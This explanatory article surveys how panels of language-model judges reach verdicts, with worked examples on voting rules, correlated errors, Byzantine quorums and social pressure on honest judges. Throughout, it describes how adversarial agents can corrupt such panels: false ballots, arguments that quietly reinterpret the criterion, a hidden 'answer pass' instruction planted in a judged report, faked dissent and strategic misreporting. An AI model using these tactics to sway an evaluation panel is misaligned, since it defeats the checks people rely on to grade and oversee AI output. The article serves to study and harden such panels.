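# Voting and judging by panels of language models: adversarial voters and drifting criteria

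## How a panel of language models reaches a verdict

A language model can both write text and grade it. Given an essay, a piece of code or another model's answer, along with instructions on what counts as good, it returns a score, a label or a preference. Researchers call a model in this role a large language model (LLM) judge. Developers use LLM judges to compare models, filter training data and supply the reward signal when training new models. An agent is a model with an assigned role and sometimes its own memory or tools. A panel is a group of these agents that judge the same item and return a single verdict.

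### From one judge to several

According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), people turned to LLM judges because automatic metrics miss nuance and human graders cannot keep up with the volume. But a single LLM judge tends to favour long answers and answers that resemble its own output. It also rates how plausible a text sounds without checking it against outside evidence, and its scores become coarser when it has to cover many requirements in one pass.

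A panel mostly helps with the favouritism. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4, then the default judge, with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect). On the factual questions in Natural Questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. On HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, the panel scored 0.867, above GPT-4's 0.830 but slightly below the 0.873 that Haiku scored alone. Running the panel cost seven to eight times less than running GPT-4.

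The comparison somewhat overstates the panel's advantage. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink the task, its agreement on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap between GPT-4 and the panel of three other judges.

Panels now do work that people would otherwise do. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a jury of three models that scored ten systems' diagnoses on 300 patient records, because the task required more than 10,000 scores, too many for any expert panel to produce. In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 vote on whether to keep or revert changes to a search engine's ranking code, and a human scientist steps in when they disagree on direction.

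### The four parts of a panel decision

Every panel decision has an item, a criterion, ballots and an aggregation rule. The item is what the agents judge. The criterion is the standard they apply, including its wording, its threshold and the verdicts it permits. A ballot is the label, score or ranking that one agent submits, sometimes with reasons. The aggregation rule turns the ballots into the verdict.

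As a running example, suppose seven agents receive a report and decide whether it passes the criterion "every factual claim is supported by a cited source". Each agent votes "pass" or "fail" and gives a sentence or two of reasons. The majority decides, so four matching votes are enough. The criterion doesn't specify whether common knowledge needs a citation, or whether a source "supports" a claim if it only makes the claim likely. Taken literally, the criterion fails a report that has one unsupported date among two hundred good claims, and some agents will probably find that too strict. If they start to apply a softer standard without saying so, the criterion has drifted, even though its wording hasn't changed.

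The form of the judges' votes limits how a panel can combine them. Verga and colleagues used a majority vote when their judges answered "correct" or "incorrect", but averaged the scores when the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, because three judges using that scale often produced no clear majority.

### Counting, agreeing, or letting one agent decide

Much of the research on panels comes from work on multi-agent debate, in which agents exchange arguments over several rounds before the system answers. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. The group decides collectively in 52.3% of the designs, and a designated judge decides in 39.1%. Another 4.0% combine the two, typically by calling in a judge if the group fails to decide. Among the 97 designs with a formal resolution procedure, 46.4% use a majority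 vote and 20.6% use consensus. Motger and colleagues think the usual design reflects convention more than systematic comparison.

"Voting" covers several rules. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested four:

- In simple voting, each agent names one option and the option with the most votes wins.
- In ranked voting, each agent orders all the options, and the option with the best combined position wins.
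- In cumulative voting, each agent spreads up to 25 points over the options as it likes.
- In approval voting, each agent names every option it finds acceptable.

These rules can turn the same opinions into different verdicts. Suppose the seven agents may also answer "revise". Three prefer "pass", then "revise", then "fail". Two prefer "revise", then "fail", then "pass". The last two prefer "fail", then "revise", then "pass". Under simple voting the report passes with three votes, against two for each of the other options, although four of the seven agents put "pass" last. Under ranked voting the lowest total wins, so the verdict is "revise", whose positions add up to 12, compared with 15 for each of the others. "Revise" also wins under approval voting if every agent approves its top two options, with seven approvals to four for "fail" and three for "pass". Under cumulative voting the result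 depends on how strongly the agents feel. If the three supporters of "pass" each put all 25 of their points on it, while the other four agents each give 15 points to their first choice and 10 to their second, "pass" wins with 75 points to 50 for each of the others.

Kaesberg and colleagues found that approval voting ended without an agreed answer in 59% of cases, because the agents tended to approve everything, which produced ties.

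Under consensus, agents reach a verdict through discussion, without a separate vote. They take turns responding, each either agreeing with the previous message or proposing an improvement. Once enough of them agree in a row, the discussion ends and the last agent writes out the answer. Kaesberg and colleagues tested thresholds of more than half, more than 66% and all of the agents. A panel that votes can also require unanimity. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a committee of judges accepts generated SQL code only when every judge agrees. This makes wrong acceptances less likely, but it also lets a single judge block good code.

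The remaining procedure gives the decision to one agent. In Kaesberg's 2024 master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, which preceded the joint paper, the agents discussed for three rounds and wrote their final answers. A new, neutral agent then read those answers and composed the verdict. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses a similar "representative agent", instructed to integrate everyone's views into one conclusion. Such an agent doesn't have to follow the vote count, so it could pass the report even if six of seven agents failed it, because the seventh wrote the most convincing answer.

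Small procedural defaults can also affect the verdict. In Kaesberg's setup, a tied vote sends the agents back for another round, and if there is still no winner after the last round, the first agent's answer stands. An adversarial first agent could therefore get its answer adopted if the vote stayed deadlocked.

### Voting against consensus

Most studies change several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the decision procedure. Kaesberg and colleagues changed only the procedure. Three agents answered questions from three tests of knowledge and three of reasoning. All three ran on the same small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but had different expert personas. Each test used a sample of 152 to 375 questions and was run three times. Voting did better on reasoning tasks, by 13.2 percentage points on average, and consensus did better on knowledge tasks, by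 2.8.

Kaesberg's thesis makes the same comparison for the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, and the pattern of results is different. The table gives average scores in per cent. The voting averages leave out approval voting, and the last column shows the larger model working alone, prompted to reason step by step.

| Test | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B | One model, 70B |
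|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

Two thirds of the 13.2 points come from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. Kaesberg advises caution about that result, since the 8B model had trouble following the prompt both under consensus and when it answered alone. The 70B model had no such trouble, and its gap on MuSR disappears. On StrategyQA the two procedures hardly differ at either size. With the larger model, the consensus lead on knowledge shrinks to less than a point on average, which is within the variation between runs. The difference that remains is on SQuAD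 2.0, where voting leads by about 13 points at both sizes. The last column shows that one 70B model reasoning alone beat both kinds of panel on four of the six tests.

SQuAD 2.0, which resembles the seven agents' task, asks questions about a passage that sometimes doesn't contain the answer. With the 8B model, voting did clearly better than consensus on the answerable questions, but consensus did better on the unanswerable ones, and stricter thresholds did better still. According to Kaesberg, the unanswerable questions are designed to mislead, so one agent proposes an answer and others then vote for it, whereas under consensus several agents in a row have to accept it. Noticing that a cited source does not contain what a report claims takes much the same skill, so an average that favours voting could suggest the wrong method for this criterion.

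A later test complicates the advice to vote on reasoning tasks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, gave three-agent panels a statute and a hypothetical case and asked whether the conclusion followed. Consensus beat ranked voting on the two larger models, by 88.5% to 84.8% on Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 88.6% to 85.2% on Qwen3-32B, but voting won on both 8B models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weak models accept the first plausible answer when they have to agree, while stronger ones correct each other. That seems reasonable, but the test used only 264 questions in all. On Qwen3-32B, a majority vote among three independent samples from a single model scored 90.0%, higher than either panel.

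In both studies the agents talked before they voted, so their votes were not independent. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether talking helps. They took a vote among the first answers of five copies of the same model and compared the result with several forms of debate on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%; with Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Qwen's difference comes from one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and that form of debate 76%. Without that test, the two methods are level for Qwen, but voting still leads for Llama.

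Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent keeps a tally for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, it adds one to an answer's tally for every agent it saw choose that answer. Agents choose answers in proportion to their beliefs, so an agent's belief in the correct answer may rise or fall in a given round but does not change on average. Such a process is called a martingale. The proof assumes that agents count their peers' answers and ignore their reasons. Real agents may well be persuaded by good arguments, or by bad ones that are well written.

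Having agents answer independently before discussion seems to help. When Kaesberg had every agent write its own answer first and see the others' answers only between rounds, mean accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. All these experiments used open models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to the strongest current models. They also assumed that every panel member was trying to get the answer right.

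### Adversarial members and wrong verdicts

An adversarial voter is a panel member that tries to produce a wrong verdict. An honest voter tries to apply the stated criterion, though it may err. A panel has n members, of which k are adversarial. In the example, n is seven.

An agent can become adversarial in several ways. Someone may have tampered with its model during or after training, or the model may be sound but the agent may work for another party, such as the company that wrote the report. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) describes a mild case of competing interests, in which agents must all agree on one colour to earn anything, but each has a preferred colour. One agent urged its neighbours to choose blue and openly said that it preferred blue. An agent with more to hide would presumably give a better-sounding reason. The item being judged can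 also make agents adversarial. For example, a report might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, that instructs any language model to answer "pass". All seven agents would receive that line, so it could turn the whole panel adversarial before the vote, even if no agent was adversarial at the start.

Adversaries can attack a panel's ballots or its criterion. They attack the ballots by casting false ones or changing those of other agents. If six honest agents split three to three, one adversarial ballot decides the verdict. In general, the number of adversaries needed depends on the margin among the honest agents. An attack on the criterion can work without any false ballots. For example, an adversary might remark during the discussion that "supported by a cited source" surely means "consistent with the cited sources". Honest agents who accept this reading will, in good faith, pass a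 report they would otherwise have failed.

A correct count shows only that the verdict follows from the ballots. Even without an adversary, the ballots may all be wrong, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel in which all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper estimates that the nine judges carried as much information as about 2.2 independent voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a unanimous ten-judge panel at about 3.5. Li, Yu and Li (2026) put 32 judges at roughly two in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, when they counted only whether each judge was right or wrong.

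A panel can vote honestly and accurately and still reach a wrong verdict if its members answer a different question from the one they were given. Suppose the remark about consistency persuades all seven agents, and they pass the report unanimously. They may be right that nothing in it conflicts with its sources, but it can still contain a dozen claims that no source supports.

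## How many adversarial voters a majority can withstand

We assume for now that every honest agent applies the criterion as written, so adversaries can affect the result only through the votes. The number of adversaries a panel can withstand then depends on how accurate the honest agents are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem with adversaries

The usual argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its five assumptions. There are exactly two options, and every voter picks one. All voters are equally accurate, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently, so an error by one doesn't make an error by another more likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority of an odd-sized panel is right increases as the panel grows and approaches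 1.

If each of the seven agents is right 80% of the time, at least four of them are right on 96.7% of reports. A majority is more likely to be right when its margin is wider. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) uses a model in which each extra vote of margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one voter. That factor is 4 for the seven agents. If good and bad reports are equally common, the odds that a 4–3 verdict is right are 4 to 1, the same as for a single agent. The odds are 64 to 1 for a 5–2 verdict and 16,384 to 1 for a unanimous one.

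Now let k of the n agents be adversaries that always vote for the wrong option. The right option can win only with honest votes, so at least four of the 7 − k honest agents have to be right. For any odd n, the chance of a correct verdict is the sum of

C(n − k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − k − j)

over every j from (n + 1)/2 to n − k, where C(n − k, j) is the number of ways to pick the j honest agents who are right. The table gives the result for seven agents, in per cent.

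| Adversaries (k) | Honest accuracy 60% | Honest accuracy 80% | Honest accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0 | 96.7 | 99.7 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 33.7 | 73.7 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 41.0 | 65.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four adversaries can decide the panel's verdict because they form a majority by themselves. Fewer can make the panel less accurate than one honest judge working alone. When honest judges are 80% accurate, two adversaries are enough, lowering the panel's accuracy to 73.7%. It takes one adversary when honest judges are 60% accurate and three when they are 90% accurate.

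A larger panel helps only if the share of adversaries is small enough. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, cites a 1989 result by Owen and colleagues that holds for voters who differ in accuracy, as long as their average accuracy stays above one half. If adversaries are always wrong and every other voter has accuracy p, the average stays above one half only while the share of adversaries is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is 37.5% for p = 0.8. At that accuracy, tripling a panel of seven while keeping the same share of adversaries raises the panel's accuracy from 73.7% to 83.6% if two of the seven are adversaries, but lowers it from 41.0% to 27.5% if three are.

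An adversary has to know the right answer to vote wrong every time. The company that wrote the report only wants it to pass, so its agents would vote "pass" on both good and bad reports. With no adversaries, the panel fails 3.3% of good reports. With two of these agents, it fails only 0.7% of good reports but passes 26.3% of bad ones. A developer who tested this panel mostly on good reports would conclude that it had improved.

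Real panels seem to lose about as much accuracy to one adversary as this model predicts. Shu (2026) proves in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* that changing one ballot in an odd-sized panel can flip the verdict only if the margin is a single vote. In that study, seven language-model judges assessed 3,241 programs, and 525 of their verdicts (16.2%) were 4–3. Shu studied when to replace a judge's ballot with the result of a software test, but the same counts can be used to estimate the effect of an adversary. The majority was right in 326 of the 4–3 votes. An adversary who replaced a random judge would remove a correct ballot, and so flip the verdict, in four sevenths of those 326 votes. The panel would lose about 5.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 6.6 in the table. All of these figures assume that adversaries vote without persuading other judges.

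### When honest agents make the same mistakes

Language models don't err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how many independent votes a panel of n judges is equivalent to with the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the mean correlation between two judges' errors. The result falls from n when r is 0 to one when r is 1. The nine judges came from seven model families and judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, and 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) gives the estimate of about 2.2 effective votes mentioned earlier. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/r, about 2.6.

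The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. A simulation predicted that the panel would be right on about 94% if the same judges erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority label among 100 human annotators, and the sample deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But on three other datasets, the panel was also worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

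In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks. One task, deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, is close to what the seven agents do. Repeated samples from one model made nearly identical errors, so using seven copies of a model adds little to using one. Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.391 because it measures the correlation between the scores that Li and Hai assume underlie the yes-or-no votes, which is higher than the correlation between the votes themselves.

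In Li and Hai's model, even an infinitely large panel errs with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is a single judge's accuracy, ρ is the latent correlation, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the panel errs about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge. Adding honest models can therefore offset adversaries only up to a point.

Two adversaries cannot always outvote a panel worth two effective votes, because they still face all the honest ballots. The result depends on how those ballots fall on each item. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) models shared errors as a hidden bias that is active on some items and pushes many agents towards the same wrong answer. Suppose that 80% of reports are straightforward and honest agents judge them correctly 92.5% of the time, while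 the other 20% are misleading and honest agents judge them correctly only 30% of the time. Average accuracy is still 80%, and the correlation between errors is 0.39, as in the nine-judge panel. The table shows how often a panel of seven is right, in per cent.

| Adversaries (k) | Independent errors | Shared errors, all reports | Straightforward reports | Misleading reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
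| 0 | 96.7 | 82.4 | 99.9 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 80.8 | 99.3 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 95.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 0.8 |

Shared errors lower the number of adversaries needed to make the panel wrong. On a misleading report, about five of the seven honest agents vote wrong anyway, so usually no adversary is needed, and one is enough if the honest agents would have got it right by 4–3. With shared errors, the panel is wrong on more than a sixth of reports without any adversary, whereas with independent errors it takes one adversary to make it wrong on a tenth.

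With two or three adversaries, however, the panel with shared errors is more accurate overall than the independent one, because on straightforward reports nearly all the honest agents are right at the same time. An adversary that can't choose the reports therefore gains less from each extra vote than it would in the independent model. But a company that writes its own report can make it misleading, and may then not need to control any votes.

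### Agreement among faulty members

In computer science, the standard result is that a group can tolerate Byzantine faults in just under a third of its members. A member with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including telling some members "pass" and others "fail". *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to panels of language models. To tolerate f faulty members, a panel needs at least 3f + 1 members, and a verdict becomes final when 2f + 1 of them have signed it.

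A panel of seven agents can tolerate two faulty members (f = 2) with a quorum of five. Any two groups of five drawn from seven have at least three members in common. At most two of those are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest member won't sign two conflicting verdicts. The panel therefore can't certify both "pass" and "fail". If the two faulty members stay silent, the other five can still form a quorum.

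This argument doesn't use the fact that one of the verdicts is correct. If three honest agents misread the report and two adversaries join them, all five sign the wrong verdict and the certificate is valid. Suppose seven agents vote once, two of them are adversaries, and the honest agents err independently 20% of the time. The wrong verdict gets five votes on 5.8% of reports, the right one does on 32.8%, and neither does on the remaining 61.4%. A simple majority would return the wrong verdict on 26.3% of reports, so requiring five votes instead of four prevents many wrong verdicts, but mostly by returning no verdict.

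Xu and colleagues found that two adversaries could overturn an honest majority in the team's own protocol. In a panel of ten, the eight honest agents split 5–3 in favour of "insufficient", and the two adversaries vote "support". This makes the vote 5–5, and the published tie-break rule favours "support". Because the protocol is set up for two faulty members, it requires only five signatures, which is less than a majority of ten, so "support" receives a valid certificate. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a margin of at least one vote, which reduced the share of rounds that ended in a verdict by at most two percentage points.

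Language models also struggle to agree even without adversaries. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. An outcome counted as valid if all the honest agents ended on the same number and one of them had proposed it at the start. There was no correct number, so the test measured only agreement. With no adversaries, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when its prompt didn't mention adversaries and 59.1% when the prompt warned that there might be some, although there were none. With one to four adversaries added to eight honest agents, most failures were runs that ended without agreement, and very few runs ended on an invalid number. Both models are small, and each adversarial setting had only 25 runs.

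*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model agents working on school arithmetic withstood up to six malicious members out of seven. This does not contradict the one-third limit, because the experiment measured the accuracy of answers, while the limit concerns guaranteed agreement against the worst possible adversary. An agent that can do the arithmetic itself can presumably ignore six wrong answers. A simple majority vote among seven agents could not have withstood six malicious ones, however good the honest agent was.

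### When unanimity is weak evidence

If voters are independent, a unanimous verdict is the strongest evidence a panel can give. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* studies a court that treated unanimity as a warning. The Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, tried ordinary capital cases before 23 judges and freed the accused if all of them voted to convict. Dewan explains the rule as a defence against capture, in which a ruler or another powerful party controls the judges.

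In Dewan's model, capture occurs with probability λ, and a captured bench convicts unanimously whether or not the accused is guilty. Otherwise the judges vote independently, each with accuracy p. The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a given vote is if the accused is guilty than if the accused is innocent. Only a free bench can produce a split vote, so for j votes to convict out of n, with j below n, the ratio is (p/(1 − p))^(2j − n). For a unanimous vote it is

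((1 − λ)p^n + λ) / ((1 − λ)(1 − p)^n + λ)

which falls towards 1 as λ rises.

The same formulas apply to the seven agents, with "pass" in place of "convict". If capture never happens, the ratio is 16,384 for a 7–0 pass, 1,024 for 6–1 and 64 for 5–2. If capture happens on one report in a hundred, the ratio for 7–0 drops to about 22, lower than the ratio for 5–2. A capture rate of one report in 5,200 is enough to make a 6–1 pass stronger evidence than a unanimous one. A ratio of 22 is still fairly good evidence. If half of all reports are good, 96% of unanimous passes are correct. Capturing a whole panel of language models may be easier than capturing a bench of judges, since a hidden instruction in the report reaches every agent at once.

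These results assume that capture doesn't depend on the facts. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied the same effect in *Too good to be true*, with police line-ups as one example. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Gunn and colleagues also relaxed the assumption. If 80% of the failures occur where the hypothesis is true, confidence settles at 80% instead of 50%. If the evidence stays slightly informative during a failure, confidence falls at first and then climbs back towards certainty.

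For a panel that judges reports, the premise probably fails in the opposite direction. A company with a sound report has little reason to hide an instruction in it, so capture should occur mostly with bad reports. Suppose it never occurs with good ones. Seven honest agents with 80% accuracy pass a good report unanimously 21% of the time, so if more than 21% of bad reports contain an instruction that makes every agent pass them, a unanimous pass becomes evidence against the report. With 23 agents, the threshold falls to 0.6% because honest agents so rarely all pass a good report.

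Li and Hai's measurements suggest that ordinary shared mistakes don't look like capture. If an otherwise independent panel passed everything on one report in twenty, its votes would show almost no correlation on good reports (0.01) and a clear one on bad reports (0.17). The models that Li and Hai tested had nearly the same average latent correlation on good items (0.58) as on bad ones (0.60). None of these models was adversarial, so the result doesn't show how common capture is, but it does suggest that honest models seldom produce the one-sided consensus that Dewan's model describes. For some pairs of models, the correlation did differ between good and bad items, and Li and Hai find that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence when errors are more correlated on bad items.

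Dewan's argument also works only if fake dissent is hard to produce. The Sanhedrin's scribes wrote down each judge's reasons, and the court reconsidered the case overnight, so a planted dissenter had to defend an opinion on the record. A language model can write a plausible dissent with very little compute. If capture still occurs on one report in a hundred but half of the captured panels return 6–1, the ratio for a 6–1 pass drops from 1,024 to about 69, while the ratio for 7–0 rises to about 42.

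Under simple majority voting, an adversary needs only four votes out of seven, not unanimity. Dewan accepts this limit and applies the rule only where a captor must control every vote to be sure of the result. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after 2015 is Dewan's example of a captured court that the rule would not have helped, because the government needed only a reliable majority and the remaining judges kept dissenting.

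### Strategic ballots

An agent may also prefer some verdicts to others and cast whatever ballot serves it best. If the only options are "pass" and "fail" and the majority decides, such an agent can't do better than vote for the one it prefers. With three or more options, it can sometimes do better by misstating its preferences. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which every deterministic voting rule gives a voter a reason to do this under some preferences, provided at least three options can win and no single voter dictates the result.

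In the earlier example with "revise" as a third option, "pass" won under simple voting with three votes, against two each for "revise" and "fail". The two agents that preferred "fail" liked "pass" least, so they would do better to vote "revise", which would then win 4–3. Under ranked voting, "revise" won, and the three supporters of "pass" might try to stop it by moving it to last place on their ballots. But then "fail", their real last choice, would win with the lowest total, 12, against 15 for each of the others. An agent can misreport successfully only if it works out how its ballot will combine with the others under the voting rule.

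Even voters who all want the correct verdict may not vote according to their own judgment. Dewan cites work by Feddersen and Pesendorfer on juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the result only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who reasons from that case may conclude that the others have good evidence, and vote to convict even when the juror's own evidence points to acquittal. The jury theorem assumes that votes reflect each voter's accuracy, which would not hold for language-model agents that reasoned this way.

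Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether language models can spot profitable misreports. It has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, across five voting rules. The model receives its own preferences, the other four ballots and the tie-break rule, and then votes. A program tries every possible ballot, at most 120, and records which would have produced a result the model prefers. A profitable misreport exists in exactly half of the elections, so the benchmark can also detect models that misreport without benefit. Four prompts ask the model to vote sincerely, to vote strategically, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

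The paper reports only baselines, with no results for language models. A voter that picks valid ballots at random finds a beneficial misreport in 22.0% of the elections that have one. Its success rate ranges from 12.8% under ranked voting to 29.9% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. A model would have to do clearly better than that to show strategic skill. Even then, it would have seen the other ballots first, which agents voting at the same time cannot do.

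## Adversarial voters who also argue

The calculations for the seven agents assumed that the honest ones were 80% accurate regardless of the number of adversaries. That is reasonable if the agents vote without hearing each other. If they discuss the report first, an adversary can cast its own wrong vote and also persuade honest agents to vote wrongly. The formula for the panel's accuracy stays the same, but p, the accuracy of an honest agent, now falls as k, the number of adversaries, rises.

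The accuracy of honest agents falls at very different rates in different experiments, so the table uses two made-up rates. Each adversary lowers the accuracy of every honest agent by 5 percentage points in the third column and by 10 in the last. The figures are the percentage of reports that the seven-member panel judges correctly.

| Adversaries (k) | Ballots only | Ballots, and 5 points lost per adversary | Ballots, and 10 points lost per adversary |
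|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 41.0 | 17.9 | 6.3 |

At the higher rate, one adversary who argues does about as much damage as two who only vote, and two who argue do more damage than three who only vote. An adversary who argues may not even need a vote to do damage. If the arguments push honest agents' accuracy below 50%, the effect described by the jury theorem reverses, and each additional honest agent makes the panel less accurate.

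Experiments have looked at four things that can sway an honest judge: how many others disagree with it, how expert they seem, how long and how skilfully they argue, and what it is told about other judges' conclusions.

### The pull of numbers

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested a panel in which every voter was honest. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters judged whether content was safe or unsafe, on 200 items from each of six datasets. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading a message containing statements the researchers had written for six fictional peers. All six peers gave the wrong verdict in one version and abstained in a control version. The panel called an item unsafe if at least four of the six models did.

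When the models judged alone, they wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items as unsafe on average, and their majority vote wrongly flagged 21.6%. Asking them again with silent peers was enough to raise these rates to 56.5% and 43.0%. When the peers called harmless items unsafe, the average judge wrongly flagged 87.5% of them, and the majority vote wrongly flagged 100% in all six datasets.

Majority voting explains the last step. If five judges always raise a false alarm and the sixth does so a quarter of the time, the average false-alarm rate is 87.5%, but the panel's rate is 100% because the sixth judge is outvoted whenever it disagrees. Something close to this seems to have happened, since Qwen2.5-32B's judgments barely changed while most of the other judges flagged nearly everything.

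Hu and Qu also varied how many of the six peers gave the wrong verdict. On harmless items a judge had first called safe, one wrong peer raised the share of changed verdicts by about 12 points, and six raised it to 96%. Much of the increase came before the wrong peers formed a majority. The message also worked on items that were not borderline. Judges changed 85.7% of their verdicts on items they had rated 0 out of 10 for harm, and 65.0% on items they had rated higher.

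When a message contradicted a judge's verdict, the judge switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. The panel's miss rate on harmful items therefore rose only slightly, from 6.3% to 7.7%. If the seven agents treat "fail" as the cautious verdict, a competitor who wants the report to fail may have an easier task than the company that wants it to pass.

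Most of these judges are small, and newer models were not reliably better. In a check on about 40 harmless items per dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up every correct verdict, GPT-4o mini gave up 78–95%, GPT-4.1 mini 8–20% and GPT-5.4 mini 12–58%. The design also can't separate the effect of the number of peers from the effect of seeing an answer, because the silent peers named no verdict.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* varies only the number of adversaries around a single deciding agent. The agent reads answers and one-sentence reasons from five peers, of whom between zero and five argue for the same wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of questions the deciding agent answered correctly. The questions were about race and ethnicity, and an accompanying passage contained the answers. The peers used the same model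 as the deciding agent, except that o4-mini, a reasoning model, had GPT-4o peers.

| Adversaries among five peers | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 91.4 | 97.9 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 95.8 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 48.4 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 88.4 |
| 4 | 32.6 | 46.1 | 59.7 | 82.6 |
| 5 | 24.2 | 8.4 | 51.6 | 71.7 |

One or two adversaries had little effect on the stronger models, but their accuracy fell once three of the five peers were adversarial. It fell more sharply on questions that the passage did not settle, where the right answer was "unknown". On such questions about gender, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.4% with no adversaries to 82.7% with three and 16.7% with five.

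With two adversaries among the five peers, a plain count of the peers' answers is right whenever all three honest peers are. Qwen2.5 14B alone is right 94.4% of the time, so three independent honest peers would all be right on 84% of questions, and on more if they tend to make the same mistakes. The deciding agent was right on only 73.4%. With three adversaries, the count is always wrong, but the deciding agent was still right on 48.4%. An agent that reads the arguments can therefore find the right answer when the majority is wrong, but it can also reject a majority answer that is right.

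These figures probably overstate how much a judge yields to its peers without being instructed to. The deciding agent's instructions were to base its choice on its peers' responses, so an agent that followed the majority was partly following those instructions.

### The pull of expertise

Hu and Qu also replaced the six peers with a single speaker who claimed seniority and called harmful items safe. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 75.8%. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B each gave up about a third, and Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B gave up none. Mistral had followed almost every group that called an item unsafe. The speaker's rank may not affect it, or it may resist any pressure to answer "safe", and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

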